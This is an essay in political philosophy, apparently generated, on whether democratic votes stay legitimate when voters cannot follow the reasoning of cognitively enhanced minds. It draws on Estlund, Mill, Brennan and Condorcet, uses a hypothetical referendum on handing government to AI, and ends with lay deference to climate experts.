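# Democratic legitimacy when ordinary citizens cannot follow the arguments of cognitively enhanced minds

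## The question and the ideas it rests on

Democratic legitimacy is the property of a decision procedure among equal citizens that makes it permissible to impose the result on all of them, by force if necessary. Political theorists mostly take for granted that citizens reason at about the same level as those who govern them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, calls this assumption cognitive comparability and argues that it has gone unexamined because it has always held.

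Cognitive enhancement means raising a person's reasoning well beyond the present human range, for instance with drugs, implants or genetic changes. Emulation means running a human mind as software, which someone could then copy or speed up. AI systems could also come to outreason ordinary citizens without ever having been human. Succession is a separate idea, in which AI replaces or supersedes humanity. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes people who want AI to inherit the world from people who hope to upload or transform themselves and so count themselves among the heirs. A succession decision is a collective decision about whether and when AI should succeed humanity, and what kind of AI it should be.

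Suppose the world holds a referendum on whether, ten years from now, AI systems should take over every decision that governments make today, with no provision for taking any of it back. A cognitively enhanced woman has an argument for yes that takes a month to state, and her enhanced colleagues hear it and agree. No ordinary voter can follow it. Neither can the professors who try to summarise it on television, and their summaries contradict one another. If the campaign is honest, the count is accurate, and yes wins by 54 percent to 46, have the voters decided anything?

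### Legitimacy, authority, consent and contestation

*Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2007) distinguishes legitimacy from authority, and the distinction applies to the 46 percent. A state has legitimacy when the way it arrived at its commands makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them. Authority is the moral power to require or forbid actions through commands. A state lacks authority over a taxpayer if its tax law creates no duty to pay, and it acts illegitimately when it jails someone for not paying if doing so is wrong. After the referendum, legitimacy concerns whether police may clear a crowd that blocks the handover, while authority concerns whether the people in the crowd have a duty to go home.

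According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to mean only that people believe in a regime's right to rule. That definition is a poor guide here, because a sufficiently persuasive mind might produce the belief whether or not it was justified.

Consent is agreement that gives someone a right they would otherwise lack. Estlund points out that a surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent and only secondarily, if at all, from the surgeon's skill. He calls inferring the right to rule from superior knowledge the expert/boss fallacy. John Locke made consent the source of political authority in the seventeenth century. David Hume replied that actual states have almost always begun in violence and that hardly anyone has agreed to theirs. Locke had already argued that people consent tacitly by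 enjoying the state's benefits. Estlund rejects this because the purpose of requiring consent is to let people control whether they come under an authority, so nobody can consent without realising it.

The voters in the referendum know that they are voting yes, but they do not understand the reasons for it or, perhaps, what it involves. Patients are often in a similar position, and their consent still counts if they know in outline what will happen to them and what could go wrong. So failing to follow the argument does not by itself void consent, though not knowing the consequences might. A bigger problem for consent is that 46 percent voted no. Locke's answer was that dissenters agreed to majority rule when they joined the society. Estlund proposes "normative consent", under which refusing an authority has no effect if the refusal would be morally wrong, and the authority holds anyway. This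 idea is risky because an enhanced reasoner could argue that refusing succession is wrong, in terms no refuser can check. Estlund limits the idea by holding that normative consent creates duties but does not on its own license coercion.

Contestation is challenging a decision in a way that can change it. Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, compares the people in a democracy to both the author and the editor of the laws. Elections let them propose policies, so that good ones are not overlooked. Courts, appeals and organised opposition let them strike out policies that serve only a faction. The second role matters because, in elections, a majority can override everyone else's interests, or insiders can secretly work their own interests into policy. Pettit requires that challengers be able to argue "with some prospect of success". They can have some control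 without winning or even filing a complaint, because an editor who could have rejected an article shares responsibility for printing it, and a writer who expects rejection tones the article down beforehand.

All of this depends on someone being able to hear and weigh the challenge. After the referendum an objector may march, publish and sue, but a court of ordinary judges would have to weigh her objection against a month of reasoning that they cannot follow either. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes a similar claim about AI, treating even a technically correct AI decision as illegitimate if it bypasses recognised procedures for challenge.

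### What makes a procedure legitimate

Philosophers give three kinds of answer, which Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, sets out in an article on government by algorithm.

Instrumentalists judge a procedure by its results. The philosopher Richard Arneson argues that power over other people must be justified by those people's rights and interests, so no one is entitled to a share of political power apart from what it leads to. On this view, the referendum was legitimate if voting was the procedure most likely to reach the right answer about succession. The vote had no special claim to legitimacy if the enhanced woman would have done better by deciding alone. Danaher objects that caring only about results could excuse cruelty to witnesses whenever it produced more accurate verdicts. He doubts that anyone is a pure instrumentalist, though Arneson and Steven Wall come close.

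Rost raises a difficulty that bears more directly on the referendum. To judge a ruler by results, people need a measure of good results and some assurance that it captures what they care about. If the ruler understands the link between measures and values far better than they do, they have to ask the ruler whether the measure is sound. When the gap in understanding is large enough, judging by results therefore still depends on reasoning that people cannot follow.

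Pure proceduralists hold that only the fairness of the process counts, because people disagree too deeply about what a good result would be. On the simplest version of this view, the referendum was legitimate because everyone had one vote and an equal right to speak. Estlund replies that a coin flip is also fair, since it gives all citizens equal influence by giving them none. Nobody would accept making law by coin flip, so people must want something more from voting. Proceduralists answer that voting visibly treats people as equals in a way that a coin flip cannot. Some of them also require that the people affected by a decision be able to understand what is going on and contribute, a standard the referendum fails.

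Mixed views require both fairness and some tendency to get things right. Danaher and Estlund both hold mixed views, and Estlund models his on the jury. A jury's verdict binds the jailer even when it is mistaken, provided the trial was proper, but it would not bind him if juries chose verdicts at random. Estlund asks only that democracy do better than chance, and better than any rival procedure that every reasonable point of view could accept. For someone with a mixed view, the referendum was legitimate only if the voters, taken together, had some real tendency to answer such a question correctly, and it is hard to see where that tendency would come from.

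### Three ways of not following an argument

"Nobody can follow the argument" can describe several situations, and the existing terms do not distinguish them well. Rost separates opacity, where better tools could reveal the reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where people could see all of the reasoning and still not understand it. Danaher uses "opacity" for something close to Rost's incomprehensibility, and contrasts it with "hiddenness", the covert collection and use of people's data. A different division is more useful for voters.

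Some people cannot follow an argument because they lack the time or training. Most citizens cannot follow a dispute about pension accounting, but they could after a few years of study, as people much like them already have. Length is not necessarily a greater obstacle, since jurors have sat through trials lasting many months. If the enhanced woman's argument is merely long and technical, a few hundred ordinary citizens on paid leave could work through it and report to the rest.

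Some people can check an argument that they could never have found. Finding two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,051 may take someone a while, but they can confirm in a minute that 83 and 97 work. Similarly, an argument that took superhuman insight to discover might still break down into steps that an ordinary person can verify one at a time.

There are also arguments that people can neither find nor check. Each step might require holding thousands of considerations in mind at once, or understanding concepts that people could not be taught. Rost contrasts such arguments with a judge's 200-page opinion, which is difficult but which any sufficiently diligent reader can follow, because judge and reader have the same kind of mind.

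The remedy depends on why citizens cannot follow the argument. If they lack only time and training, they can appoint some fellow citizens to study the question. If they can check an argument that they could not have found themselves, they can insist that the reasoner set out the steps. If they can neither find nor check it, they must rely on indirect evidence, such as the reasoner's record on other questions, her motives, and whether equally capable, independent minds agree with her.

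Rost expects that humans will routinely be unable to check a superintelligent governor's reasoning, since a governor that limited itself to thoughts humans can follow would give up its advantage. This seems hasty, because much of the advantage could lie in finding answers that people can then check. How often this would happen is an open question, though it may well be less often in politics than in arithmetic.

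### When a vote becomes a formality

Requiring voters to follow the arguments is too strict a test of whether a vote is meaningful. Citizens regularly vote on matters they do not understand, and few people think this makes elections meaningless. Most voters could not explain how a central bank sets interest rates, but they can tell whether prices have gone up, and so can the legislators who question the bank's governors and help choose their successors. A vote is a formality if its result does not depend on anything the voters can judge, or if everything they know about the question comes from the party whose power is at stake.

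One way to apply the first half of the test is to imagine that the enhanced woman's argument contained a fatal error which she and her colleagues had missed. If everyone would still have voted the same way, the referendum reflected only her confidence, and the voters added no judgement of their own.

Large electorates make this worse than it sounds. By the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785, a majority choosing between two options becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, provided that each voter is more likely right than wrong and that their errors are independent. If 10,000 voters are each right 51 percent of the time, an average of 5,100 choose correctly, with a standard deviation of about 50, so the majority is right in roughly 97.7 percent of cases. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* gives 99.97 percent, which is too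 high.) Voters who can judge nothing about the question are right only 50 percent of the time, and adding more of them does not help. If 300 of the 10,000 vote as the enhanced woman advises and the other 9,700 guess, the guesses nearly cancel out and her side wins about 99.9 percent of the time. The 3 percent who follow her therefore decide the result, which is about as reliable as she is.

Instead of guessing, many real voters would vote on whether they want to live under AI rule, which they are able to judge. Pettit describes, but does not share, a common conception of democracy as the means by which a people asserts its collective will. On that conception, such a vote matters, however good or bad the arguments are. The difficulty comes when a better mind tells people that what they want is a mistake, and they set their wishes aside because it said so.

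Voters may also be able to judge the reasoner. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, calls deference politically blind when people have no reason to expect the agent's decisions to match those they would make themselves with the relevant information. Someone who knows nothing about a technical question can still defer without doing so blindly, if she has grounds for thinking that the agent shares her interests and values. In Lafont's view, choosing freely is not enough, because citizens who authorise a dictator do not live in a democracy, even if they can withdraw the authorisation later. So a vote to trust the enhanced woman could be a real decision, but only if voters have evidence about what she values.

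The second half of the test is needed because it matters where that evidence comes from. Suppose that her colleagues are the only people who can vouch for her, and that all of them stand to gain if the voters say yes. The voters might weigh everything they hear carefully and still have no more control than a jury that hears only the prosecution. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) already sees a version of this in the people building AI, who tell the public that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can make it safe. Independent questioning would help even where nobody can follow the reasoning in full. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) lists questions that someone must be able to put to a machine adviser, including what the system optimised, what evidence it left out and which failures remain plausible.

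### Why succession is a hard case

Most political mistakes can be corrected. Voters can throw out a government and courts can strike down a law, which is a large part of what makes it tolerable to defer in the meantime. Succession would remove these remedies. It would also happen only once, so voters would have no record of earlier successions by which to judge the people recommending it. After a no vote, citizens can usually hold another referendum. This asymmetry is a reason to require a stronger case for a yes vote than for a no vote, and it is part of the appeal of a "long reflection", a proposed period of deliberation about values before humanity does anything irreversible. The asymmetry weakens if delay carries dangers of its own. An advocate of succession would probably say that it does, and voters would then have to assess that claim too.

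The question also depends on values that people dispute. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the acceptability of AI successors depends on things like whether they would be conscious, be distinct individuals, and care about art and philosophy. *Why I am not a successionist* states a flat preference for a future with human descendants, even if that future holds less total value. Better reasoning would not obviously lead these two writers to agree. Estlund makes an apt comparison with religion. Even if one faith is true, its followers may not rule everyone else on that basis, because reasonable outsiders do not recognise them as knowing better. Still, any argument for succession needs at least one premise about what is worth having, and that premise might be short enough to put to voters even if the rest of the month-long argument is not.

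Finally, the best reasoners may have a stake in the answer. AI systems would receive the power that humans gave up, and enhanced or emulated people might expect a better place in the new order than everyone else. Such interests do not make an argument wrong, but they matter more than usual when nobody outside the interested group can check it. Something similar is visible among people today. Sigal Samuel of Vox, in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended a gathering of people who think AI should inherit the world. Their attendance does not imply endorsement, and Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, notes that Anthropic's chief executive has rejected the idea of handing over control, although Williams doubts his sincerity. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes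 a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who expected an AI to rule over humanity permanently. He did not prefer that outcome, but she writes that he spoke as if the question had "already been settled somewhere else and by someone else".

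## Extra votes for the educated: Mill's proposal and Estlund's objection

The idea that better reasoners should have more political power is much older than cognitive enhancement. Its best-known modern version comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who proposed giving nearly every adult a vote and educated people several.

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill begins his argument with two people who disagree about some business in which they share an interest. If it concerned only one of them, he could follow his own opinion, however foolish. Because it concerns both, one has to give way, and Mill thinks it a smaller injustice for the person with worse judgement to yield to the person with better judgement. In national affairs nobody has to yield completely, since a state can count every opinion but give some more weight.

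Mill had no direct measure of intelligence, so he used occupation instead. He assumed that an employer is on average more intelligent than a labourer, a foreman more than the men he supervises, and a banker more than a shopkeeper. Anyone who had done one of the superior jobs successfully for perhaps three years would get two or more votes, as would members of the professions and university graduates. Everyone else, however poor, could earn the extra votes by passing a voluntary examination. Mill rejected wealth as a test because it depends too much on luck, although he would have let property owners keep their existing double votes until a better test was available. He did not insist on these details, but he did insist that equal voting was "in principle wrong", because it teaches citizens that ignorance deserves as much power as knowledge.

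Mill also set limits on the extra votes. The people who hold them must never be able to outvote everyone else combined, because they would then pass laws for the benefit of their own class. He wrote that the best position for any group is to be "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason". The grounds for giving some people more votes must also be ones that the others can understand and accept as just.

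Mill opposed shutting any class out of politics altogether, because politicians do not address people without a vote and even well-meaning rulers overlook them. But he would have refused the vote to anyone who could not copy out a sentence and do a sum in front of the registrar, anyone who paid no taxes, and anyone who had received poor relief in the previous five years or so.

Under Mill's rules, the enhanced woman in the referendum on AI rule would get extra votes if ordinary voters could see why she deserved them, but she and her colleagues could not decide the result by themselves.

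### The university seats

Britain never adopted Mill's scheme, but it already had a small version. James I gave Oxford and Cambridge two seats each in Parliament in 1603, and other universities gained seats later. History Today's *One Election Too Many* recounts that graduates could vote twice well into the twentieth century, once where they lived and once for a university member. Defenders said that members without local interests could be more dispassionate, and often mentioned that Isaac Newton had sat for Cambridge.

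The Labour government abolished the seats, and plural voting generally, in the Representation of the People Act 1948. The Home Secretary, James Chuter Ede, argued when moving the third reading of the UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* that a person should vote because he lives in a place, not because of "some other circumstance peculiar to himself". He also quoted Herbert Samuel, a former Liberal leader, who had written that "a high education is no guarantee of political wisdom".

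Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Labour won none of the twelve university seats in its 1945 landslide, according to Uncomfortable Oxford's *MPs for MAs?*, and Winston Churchill summed up the government's position as "no brains wanted". In the nineteenth century Oxford's graduates had elected only one Liberal, William Gladstone, and they eventually voted him out. By 2019 British graduates preferred Labour to the Conservatives by 43 percent to 29. The graduates of one period may have judged no worse than those of the other, but a degree is evidently associated with other things, such as class and party, and these can change completely while the qualification is still called the same thing.

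### A right to competent voters

Mill's argument concerns what superior judgement deserves, while Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, considers what voters owe to the people they help to govern. He describes three juries. One ignores the evidence, another relies on bizarre conspiracy theories, and a third convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that the defendant has no duty to accept any of these verdicts and that the state may not enforce them.

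From this he draws what he calls the competence principle. It is unjust to use force to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to alter their prospects significantly, if the body that decides is incompetent or morally unreasonable, or makes that particular decision incompetently or unreasonably. The principle applies to each decision separately, so a jury's good record does not justify enforcing a verdict it reached by guesswork. A careful jury can convict an innocent person without violating the principle, because it does not require correct answers.

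Brennan then extends the principle to elections. A majority that votes at random, or out of racism, imposes a government on children, foreign residents and the voters who took more care, none of whom can opt out. He suggests requiring people to pass an examination, something like a driving test, on basic social science and the candidates before they can vote.

The voters who backed AI rule on the enhanced woman's word might pass this standard. Brennan imagines a voter called Sally who knows nothing about the candidates except that her clever and reasonable sister supports one of them. He allows that Sally may be a competent voter if she has good evidence of her sister's credentials, although she would fail a written test. By the same reasoning, the voters in the referendum were competent if they had good grounds for trusting the enhanced woman.

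The comparison with juries is also weaker because a state cannot replace the voters it dismisses. A judge who dismisses a bad jury can swear in a new one from the same public after questioning a few dozen people. A state would have to sort millions of people with a test written by somebody in power, and then leave the decision to the voters who remain.

### The argument in three premises

Estlund's word for rule by those who know best is "epistocracy". He breaks the usual argument for it into three premises, here in simpler words:

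1. Some political questions have right answers.
2. Some people know more of those answers than others do.
3. When some people know more, that justifies giving them authority over people who know less.

If all three are true, those who know more should rule. Mill accepts the first two and a milder version of the third, since he wants the wise to have more votes than others but not sole control.

Some democrats deny the first premise and treat politics as a matter of preference. Others deny the second because they think nobody knows better than anyone else. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, points out that if no policy is better than another, or if nobody can tell which is, it is hard to explain what people are doing when they criticise a minister or choose between candidates.

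Estlund therefore accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, as Viehoff does for a different reason. Brennan agrees with Estlund about all three but thinks a case for restricting the vote does not need the third. A subtler way to resist the second premise is to grant that some individuals know more than others but hold that the electorate as a whole knows more than any individual.

### Whether the crowd knows best

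Condorcet's jury theorem is the usual support for that claim. Suppose three experts, each right 90 percent of the time, decide by majority. All three are right in 72.9 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and exactly two are right in another 24.3 percent (3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1), so the majority is right 97.2 percent of the time. If 1,001 ordinary voters are each right only 55 percent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right in more than 99 percent of cases, which is more often than the experts. If those voters are each right 45 percent of the time, their majority is right in less than 1 percent of cases.

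Independence means that one voter's mistake makes nobody else's mistake more likely. Real voters watch the same news and grow up with the same prejudices, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and this limits how accurate a majority can be. Suppose one question in ten contains a trap. The 1,001 voters are each right only 30 percent of the time on those questions and about 58 percent of the time on the rest, so their average is still 55 percent. The majority will get almost all the ordinary questions right and almost all the trap questions wrong. It will therefore be right about 90 percent of the time, and adding a million voters who fall for the same traps will not improve on that.

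Enhanced reasoners have the same problem. If three of them were enhanced by the same procedure and share its blind spots, their agreement may be worth little more than one opinion. A thousand copies of one emulated mind, reasoning the same way from the same evidence, would add almost nothing to the first copy's opinion.

Estlund gives the theorem little weight, for three reasons. First, many political choices have more than two options, and even when a vote is between two, nothing ensures that the best option is on the ballot. Second, the theorem needs individual voters to be noticeably better than chance. Third, they may well be worse than chance, since people who hold systematically racist or sexist views can be wrong on matters of race or sex nearly every time. The second reason is stronger than Estlund realises, because he says that a majority of 1,000 voters who are each right 51 percent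 of the time is almost certain to be right, when the probability is actually about 73 percent.

Landa and Pevnick add in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy* that voters form their opinions under pressure from campaigns. A campaign's success depends partly on money and data about its audience, so there is no reason to assume that campaigns push people towards the truth on average.

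A modern follower of Mill might respond by weighting the votes. Mulligan, in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, proposes to extend the vote as widely as possible and weight each vote by the voter's competence. If voters' errors are independent, the group is most accurate on a question with two options when each voter's weight is proportional to the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the voter's probability of being right. For each vote given to someone who is right 55 percent of the time, someone who is right 90 percent of the time should then get about 11, and someone who is right 99.99 percent of the time only about 46.

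That is surprisingly democratic, since even a nearly infallible adviser could not outvote a small town. But the formula gives a weight of zero to anyone who is right only half the time. If ordinary voters cannot judge the enhanced woman's argument at all, they will be right only half the time in the referendum, and any reason to count their votes must be something other than accuracy.

### Estlund's reply

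One such reason is that knowing the answer does not entitle anyone to impose it. Thinking that it does is the expert/boss fallacy. In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound, Estlund extended his comparison with religion to economists. If whoever knows best could make and enforce the law, whether Catholics may rule would depend only on whether Catholicism is true. He thinks the principle is no better when applied to economists.

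He replaces that principle with the qualified acceptability requirement, under which nobody has legitimate power over others without a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view. A point of view is disqualified if it is, for instance, crazy or vicious, so Nazis have no veto. But a view can be false and still qualified, as atheism would be if Catholic doctrine were true. The requirement also applies to claims to know better. If reasonable people can doubt that the supposed experts are experts, the claim cannot justify the experts' power over them. Danaher applies the same reasoning to algorithms.

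The requirement needs a defence of its own. David Enoch complained that Estlund offers little positive argument for it and decides case by case which views are qualified. Estlund (2009), in *Reply to Commentators*, largely concedes both points. His positive case is that the requirement extends the idea of religious toleration, and he has no general account of where the boundary between qualified and unqualified views lies. He regards these as limitations rather than faults, since every argument has to start somewhere. That is fair up to a point, but the boundary matters a great deal, because rulers may ignore any view that counts as unreasonable.

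Estlund also raises what is known as the demographic objection to epistocracy, which would apply even if everyone agreed that education improves judgement. Any test that selects for education will also select for other traits, and those traits may harm the group's judgement more than education helps it. American college graduates, for example, were once overwhelmingly white, male, wealthy and Christian. A careful epistocrat could correct for these traits, as Caplan did in his research. Estlund replies that people know to check for them only because of what they have learned from history. There may be other such traits that nobody has thought of, and he holds that a reasonable citizen may object on that ground without being able to name one.

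It seems too easy to object to a bias that nobody can detect. Estlund supports his objection with the example of literacy tests for voters, which American officials used to keep black citizens from voting. He thinks such a test would be objectionable even if it had no detectable skew by race, class, sex or religion, and that the possibility of hidden bias best explains why, though he admits that he has no further argument for this. The example gives him less support than he needs, because Mill's reasons against exclusion would also explain why the test seems objectionable. People who lose the vote lose a protection, and they may reasonably feel insulted, whether or not those who pass the test share a hidden bias.

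Another critic, Yuval Eylon, asked why hidden bias does not count equally against majority rule, since a stable majority could share one too. Estlund answers that majority rule singles nobody out in advance. The majority is whoever voted the same way, so no citizen can ask "why them and not me?" Defenders of epistocracy have to answer that question for everyone it leaves out. Estlund's argument still requires majority rule to do better than chance, and he is unsure whether reasonable people could doubt that existing democracies do. He therefore makes the weaker claim that majority rule would do better than chance if voters cared enough about the common good.

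### Brennan's answer

Brennan replies to the charge of fallacy by replacing the third premise with an "anti-authority tenet", which holds that when people are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics, this justifies *not* granting them authority over others. He therefore has to show only that certain people should not have authority, not that experts should.

This avoids the fallacy as Estlund defines it, but perhaps not the problem behind it. Votes are shares of a fixed total, so taking them from some people gives more power to the rest. If ten people make a decision together and nine lose their votes, the tenth becomes the boss, although nobody has argued that she should be. This hardly matters when few people are excluded, but if only a handful of enhanced reasoners could pass the test, Brennan's tenet would lead to the same government as the premise he gave up.

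He accepts the qualified acceptability requirement and agrees that a voter examination appears to violate it, because reasonable people will disagree about where competence begins. He argues that universal suffrage is also unjust, because it subjects people to incompetent decisions, and he thinks it is the worse of the two. In a passage that Landa and Pevnick quote, he writes, "Restricted suffrage is about as unjust as voting age laws." Everyone can accept that young children should not vote, and people disagree only about the exact age. But a voting age excludes everyone for the same number of years, while an examination could exclude some adults for life.

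Brennan later argues in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (2018) that some forms of epistocracy escape the demographic objection. Landa and Pevnick give his "government by simulated oracle" as an example. Everyone votes, and a statistical model then estimates what the same public would have chosen if it had been better informed. In principle, no group gains power over another. The difficulty is now in designing the model, because somebody has to decide what counts as being informed.

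### Two other routes

Viehoff mentions the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen among those who doubt that an acceptability requirement rules out every form of epistocracy. This seems right, because the requirement excludes only experts whose standing reasonable people can dispute. Lippert-Rasmussen denies that greater expertise always justifies greater power for a different reason: the choice of decision-makers can change the options available. A population that trusts its government may accept a tax or a quarantine that it would resist if a council of experts imposed it. Ordinary voters might therefore achieve a better result than experts who always chose the best option available to them.

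Landa and Pevnick accept much of the epistocrat's case and argue that elected government already satisfies it. Estlund argues that epistocracy, unlike democracy, makes some people permanently subject to others. Landa and Pevnick answer that his account of democracy fits direct democracy at best, because only officials rule in a representative democracy.

Landa and Pevnick think giving legislators more power than ordinary citizens can be justified. First, a legislator has good reason to study the issues, because her vote is far more likely than a citizen's to decide the outcome and she can lose her seat if things go badly. These incentives would improve almost any reasonably able person, so nobody has to agree beforehand about who is superior. Second, voters can replace officials who perform poorly. If a bias leads to bad results, repeated elections should gradually remove the people who have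 it, even if nobody identifies the bias. Landa and Pevnick present this as what well-designed institutions could achieve, and they concede that many existing democracies fall short.

Their account suggests that enhanced people could hold ordinary political office without much difficulty. Voters would not need to follow an enhanced finance minister's reasoning, as long as they could tell whether they were better off and were free to elect someone else. Neither condition holds for the referendum on AI rule, because voters would learn how AI rule had affected them only after the last election in which they could reject it.

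Viehoff reaches Estlund's conclusion without an acceptability requirement. He adapts the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that authority must serve the people under it. On this view, an expert's commands can bind me if obeying them makes up for my own poor judgement and so helps me do what I ought to do anyway. They can help only if I can tell who the expert is, which Viehoff calls the identifiability condition. He adds a convergence condition: most citizens must be able to identify the same expert, because political authority has to cover a whole community.

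He doubts that both conditions can hold at once. People can tell a good shoemaker from a bad one without being able to make shoes, because they know whether their feet hurt. But they can judge someone's record on moral questions only by their own considered moral views, so citizens with different views will pick different experts. They might agree if they all relied on an outward sign, such as a title, without asking why it matters. But ambitious people would then acquire the title without the wisdom, and nobody would be well placed to notice.

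Viehoff overstates how good people must be at identifying experts when he says they must be better at it than at judging the question itself. Suppose a citizen is right 60 percent of the time on her own, a true expert is right 90 percent of the time, and a false expert is right 50 percent of the time. She gains by deferring if she picks the true expert more than 25 percent of the time. That threshold would rise to two-thirds only if false experts were always wrong. The skill she needs therefore depends on how harmful the false experts are, and it is high mainly where someone is trying to deceive her.

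Estlund's argument concerns only whether citizens have a duty to obey people *because* they are experts. If an office already has authority for some other reason, such as democratic election, he sees no objection to voters preferring an expert to fill it.

### When nobody can doubt who reasons better

Most of these replies rely on doubt about who the experts are. That doubt would be gone if the enhanced woman and her colleagues had predicted wars and recessions better than anyone else for thirty years, if ordinary experts had eventually agreed whenever the group said they had made a mistake, and if every reasonable citizen accepted that the group reasoned better. What objection to their rule would remain?

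Estlund defends democracy as better than any rival that every qualified point of view could accept. If all those points of view came to accept that rule by the enhanced would be better still, his own standard would favour it. Inferring the right of the enhanced to rule from their knowledge alone would still be a fallacy, but general acceptance would supply the missing step. Viehoff's conditions would also be easier to meet, since everyone could identify the same experts. Viehoff says openly that his argument depends on facts about how people in diverse societies disagree.

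The thirty-year record, however, shows only that the enhanced reason better about matters that others can eventually check. There is no similar record on what is worth wanting, for the reason Viehoff gives about moral experts. A citizen can consistently believe that the enhanced woman is right about what AI rule would bring while doubting that she is a better judge of whether that would be good. People who reason better may also tend to have better values, since they notice more of their own inconsistencies. But the citizen's doubt is still reasonable, and under Estlund's requirement it does not have to be correct.

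The objection from hidden bias still partly applies to enhanced people. Estlund worried that a bias might cancel out the benefits of education, which is plausible because the benefits of a degree are modest. If enhanced people are vastly better at working out what is true, only an enormous bias could make them worse than ordinary people on questions of fact. But greater ability makes mistaken aims more dangerous. If the people who volunteer for enhancement tend to care unusually little about family life, or the procedure makes them care less, their skill would help them build a world with less of it, and they might all agree that nothing was missing.

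The objection that educated voters have a stake in the outcome is stronger, because it does not depend on doubting anyone's ability. Even the best judge in the country may not hear her own divorce case. Mill accepted that the educated were wiser, but he limited their extra votes so that they could not outvote everyone else, because he expected them to favour themselves. Since the limit rests on the danger of self-interest, it would apply equally to cognitively enhanced voters, even if they were right about everything except how much their own interests matter.

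Mill's distinction between private and shared matters is also somewhat persuasive. He was right that someone has to give way when a decision is shared, and this weakens Estlund's comparison with a surgeon. But a succession decision could include matters that are not shared in the same way, such as whether a particular person goes on living or has her mind copied into a computer. On those matters she is like the surgeon's patient, who has reason to listen but may still refuse.

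The phrase "no qualified person can doubt" creates a further danger. Estlund has no general account of who is qualified, so someone has to decide whether the remaining doubters are reasonable. If the enhanced decide, they can satisfy the requirement by classing every doubter as unreasonable, perhaps with an argument that the doubters cannot follow.

Something like undisputed superiority already exists in narrow fields. Jeffrey, in *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, argues that most people accept the credentials of experts in medicine or climate science, and that institutions of such experts could issue binding directives within their fields. To keep citizens involved, she would have the institutions offer several workable options and let people choose. In the referendum, the enhanced might set out four futures that they agree are achievable, including one that keeps human government,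 and let the voters choose. The voters would apply their own values and leave feasibility to those best able to judge it. They would still have to trust that the list was complete, though the people drawing it up would be among those with the most to gain.

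## Citizens and climate science: deferring to experts one cannot check

Voters already decide matters that depend on reasoning they cannot follow. Whether a carbon tax is worth its cost depends partly on how much the planet will warm, which scientists estimate using computer models that few voters could check, even with the code. Philosophers use the term epistemic deference for a voter's accepting the estimate because climate scientists are better placed to make it, and not because she has weighed the evidence.

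Suppose a bus driver has to vote on a carbon tax next week and has one free evening to find out whether human activity is warming the planet. She cannot learn atmospheric physics in that time, but she may be able to work out whom to believe.

A citizen who believes climate scientists has not agreed to let them set the tax. To think otherwise is the expert/boss fallacy. *Expert Authority and Objectivity* (Watson 2025) likewise separates authority over what people should believe from power over what they do. Its example is Cassandra, the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. She was right, but people who had no way of knowing this were not to blame for doubting her. Similarly, the enhanced woman could be right about AI rule without the 46 percent who voted no having been unreasonable.

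### Judging experts without judging the science

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert must be blind, because she does not have the expert's reasons. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) answers that she can have her own reasons to think the expert's reasons are good. He describes five kinds of evidence that could help someone choose between experts who disagree: the quality of their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

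A bus driver watching a climate scientist debate a sceptic cannot tell whether a claim about ocean heat is true, but she may notice that one speaker answers every objection while the other repeatedly fails to. Goldman treats this as modest evidence that the first speaker knows more. Speed and polish are weaker evidence, because a speaker can be coached in both.

Agreement among experts can tell a citizen more than a debate between them, provided the experts would not all have made the same mistake. Suppose a bus driver thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an expert who is right 90 percent of the time tells her that it is true. The odds are now 9 to 1. If a second, equally reliable expert independently reaches the same answer, the odds rise to 81 to 1, or 98.8 percent. Suppose instead that the second expert agrees with the first 95 percent of the time when the first is right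 and 50 percent of the time when the first is wrong. The second opinion multiplies the odds by only 1.9 (0.95 ÷ 0.5), and the probability rises to about 94 percent. If the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, the probability stays at 90 percent. In Goldman's example, a guru's disciples believe everything he believes, so the agreement of a thousand disciples adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

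In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) argues that an opinion can add evidence even when it is not independent of others. One reason to agree is that followers often choose whom to follow. If most physicists who cannot check a climate model still trust the people who built it more than the people who attack it, a layperson can learn something about both groups from that trust. Goldman could reply that he already counts this as experts appraising other experts. He understands credentials the same way, since a degree records that established experts were satisfied with someone's training.

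Outsiders can often discover an expert's conflicts of interest. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to notice, and it makes agreement within the field weaker evidence.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence laypeople have for judging experts. Laypeople can check some of an expert's past answers because some claims become easy to verify with time. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. Someone who cannot repair an air conditioner can still tell when it is blowing cold air again. Where there are thousands of possible answers, as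 when a doctor chooses a drug, repeated success is unlikely to be luck. Experts who have proved themselves in this way can vouch for the people they train.

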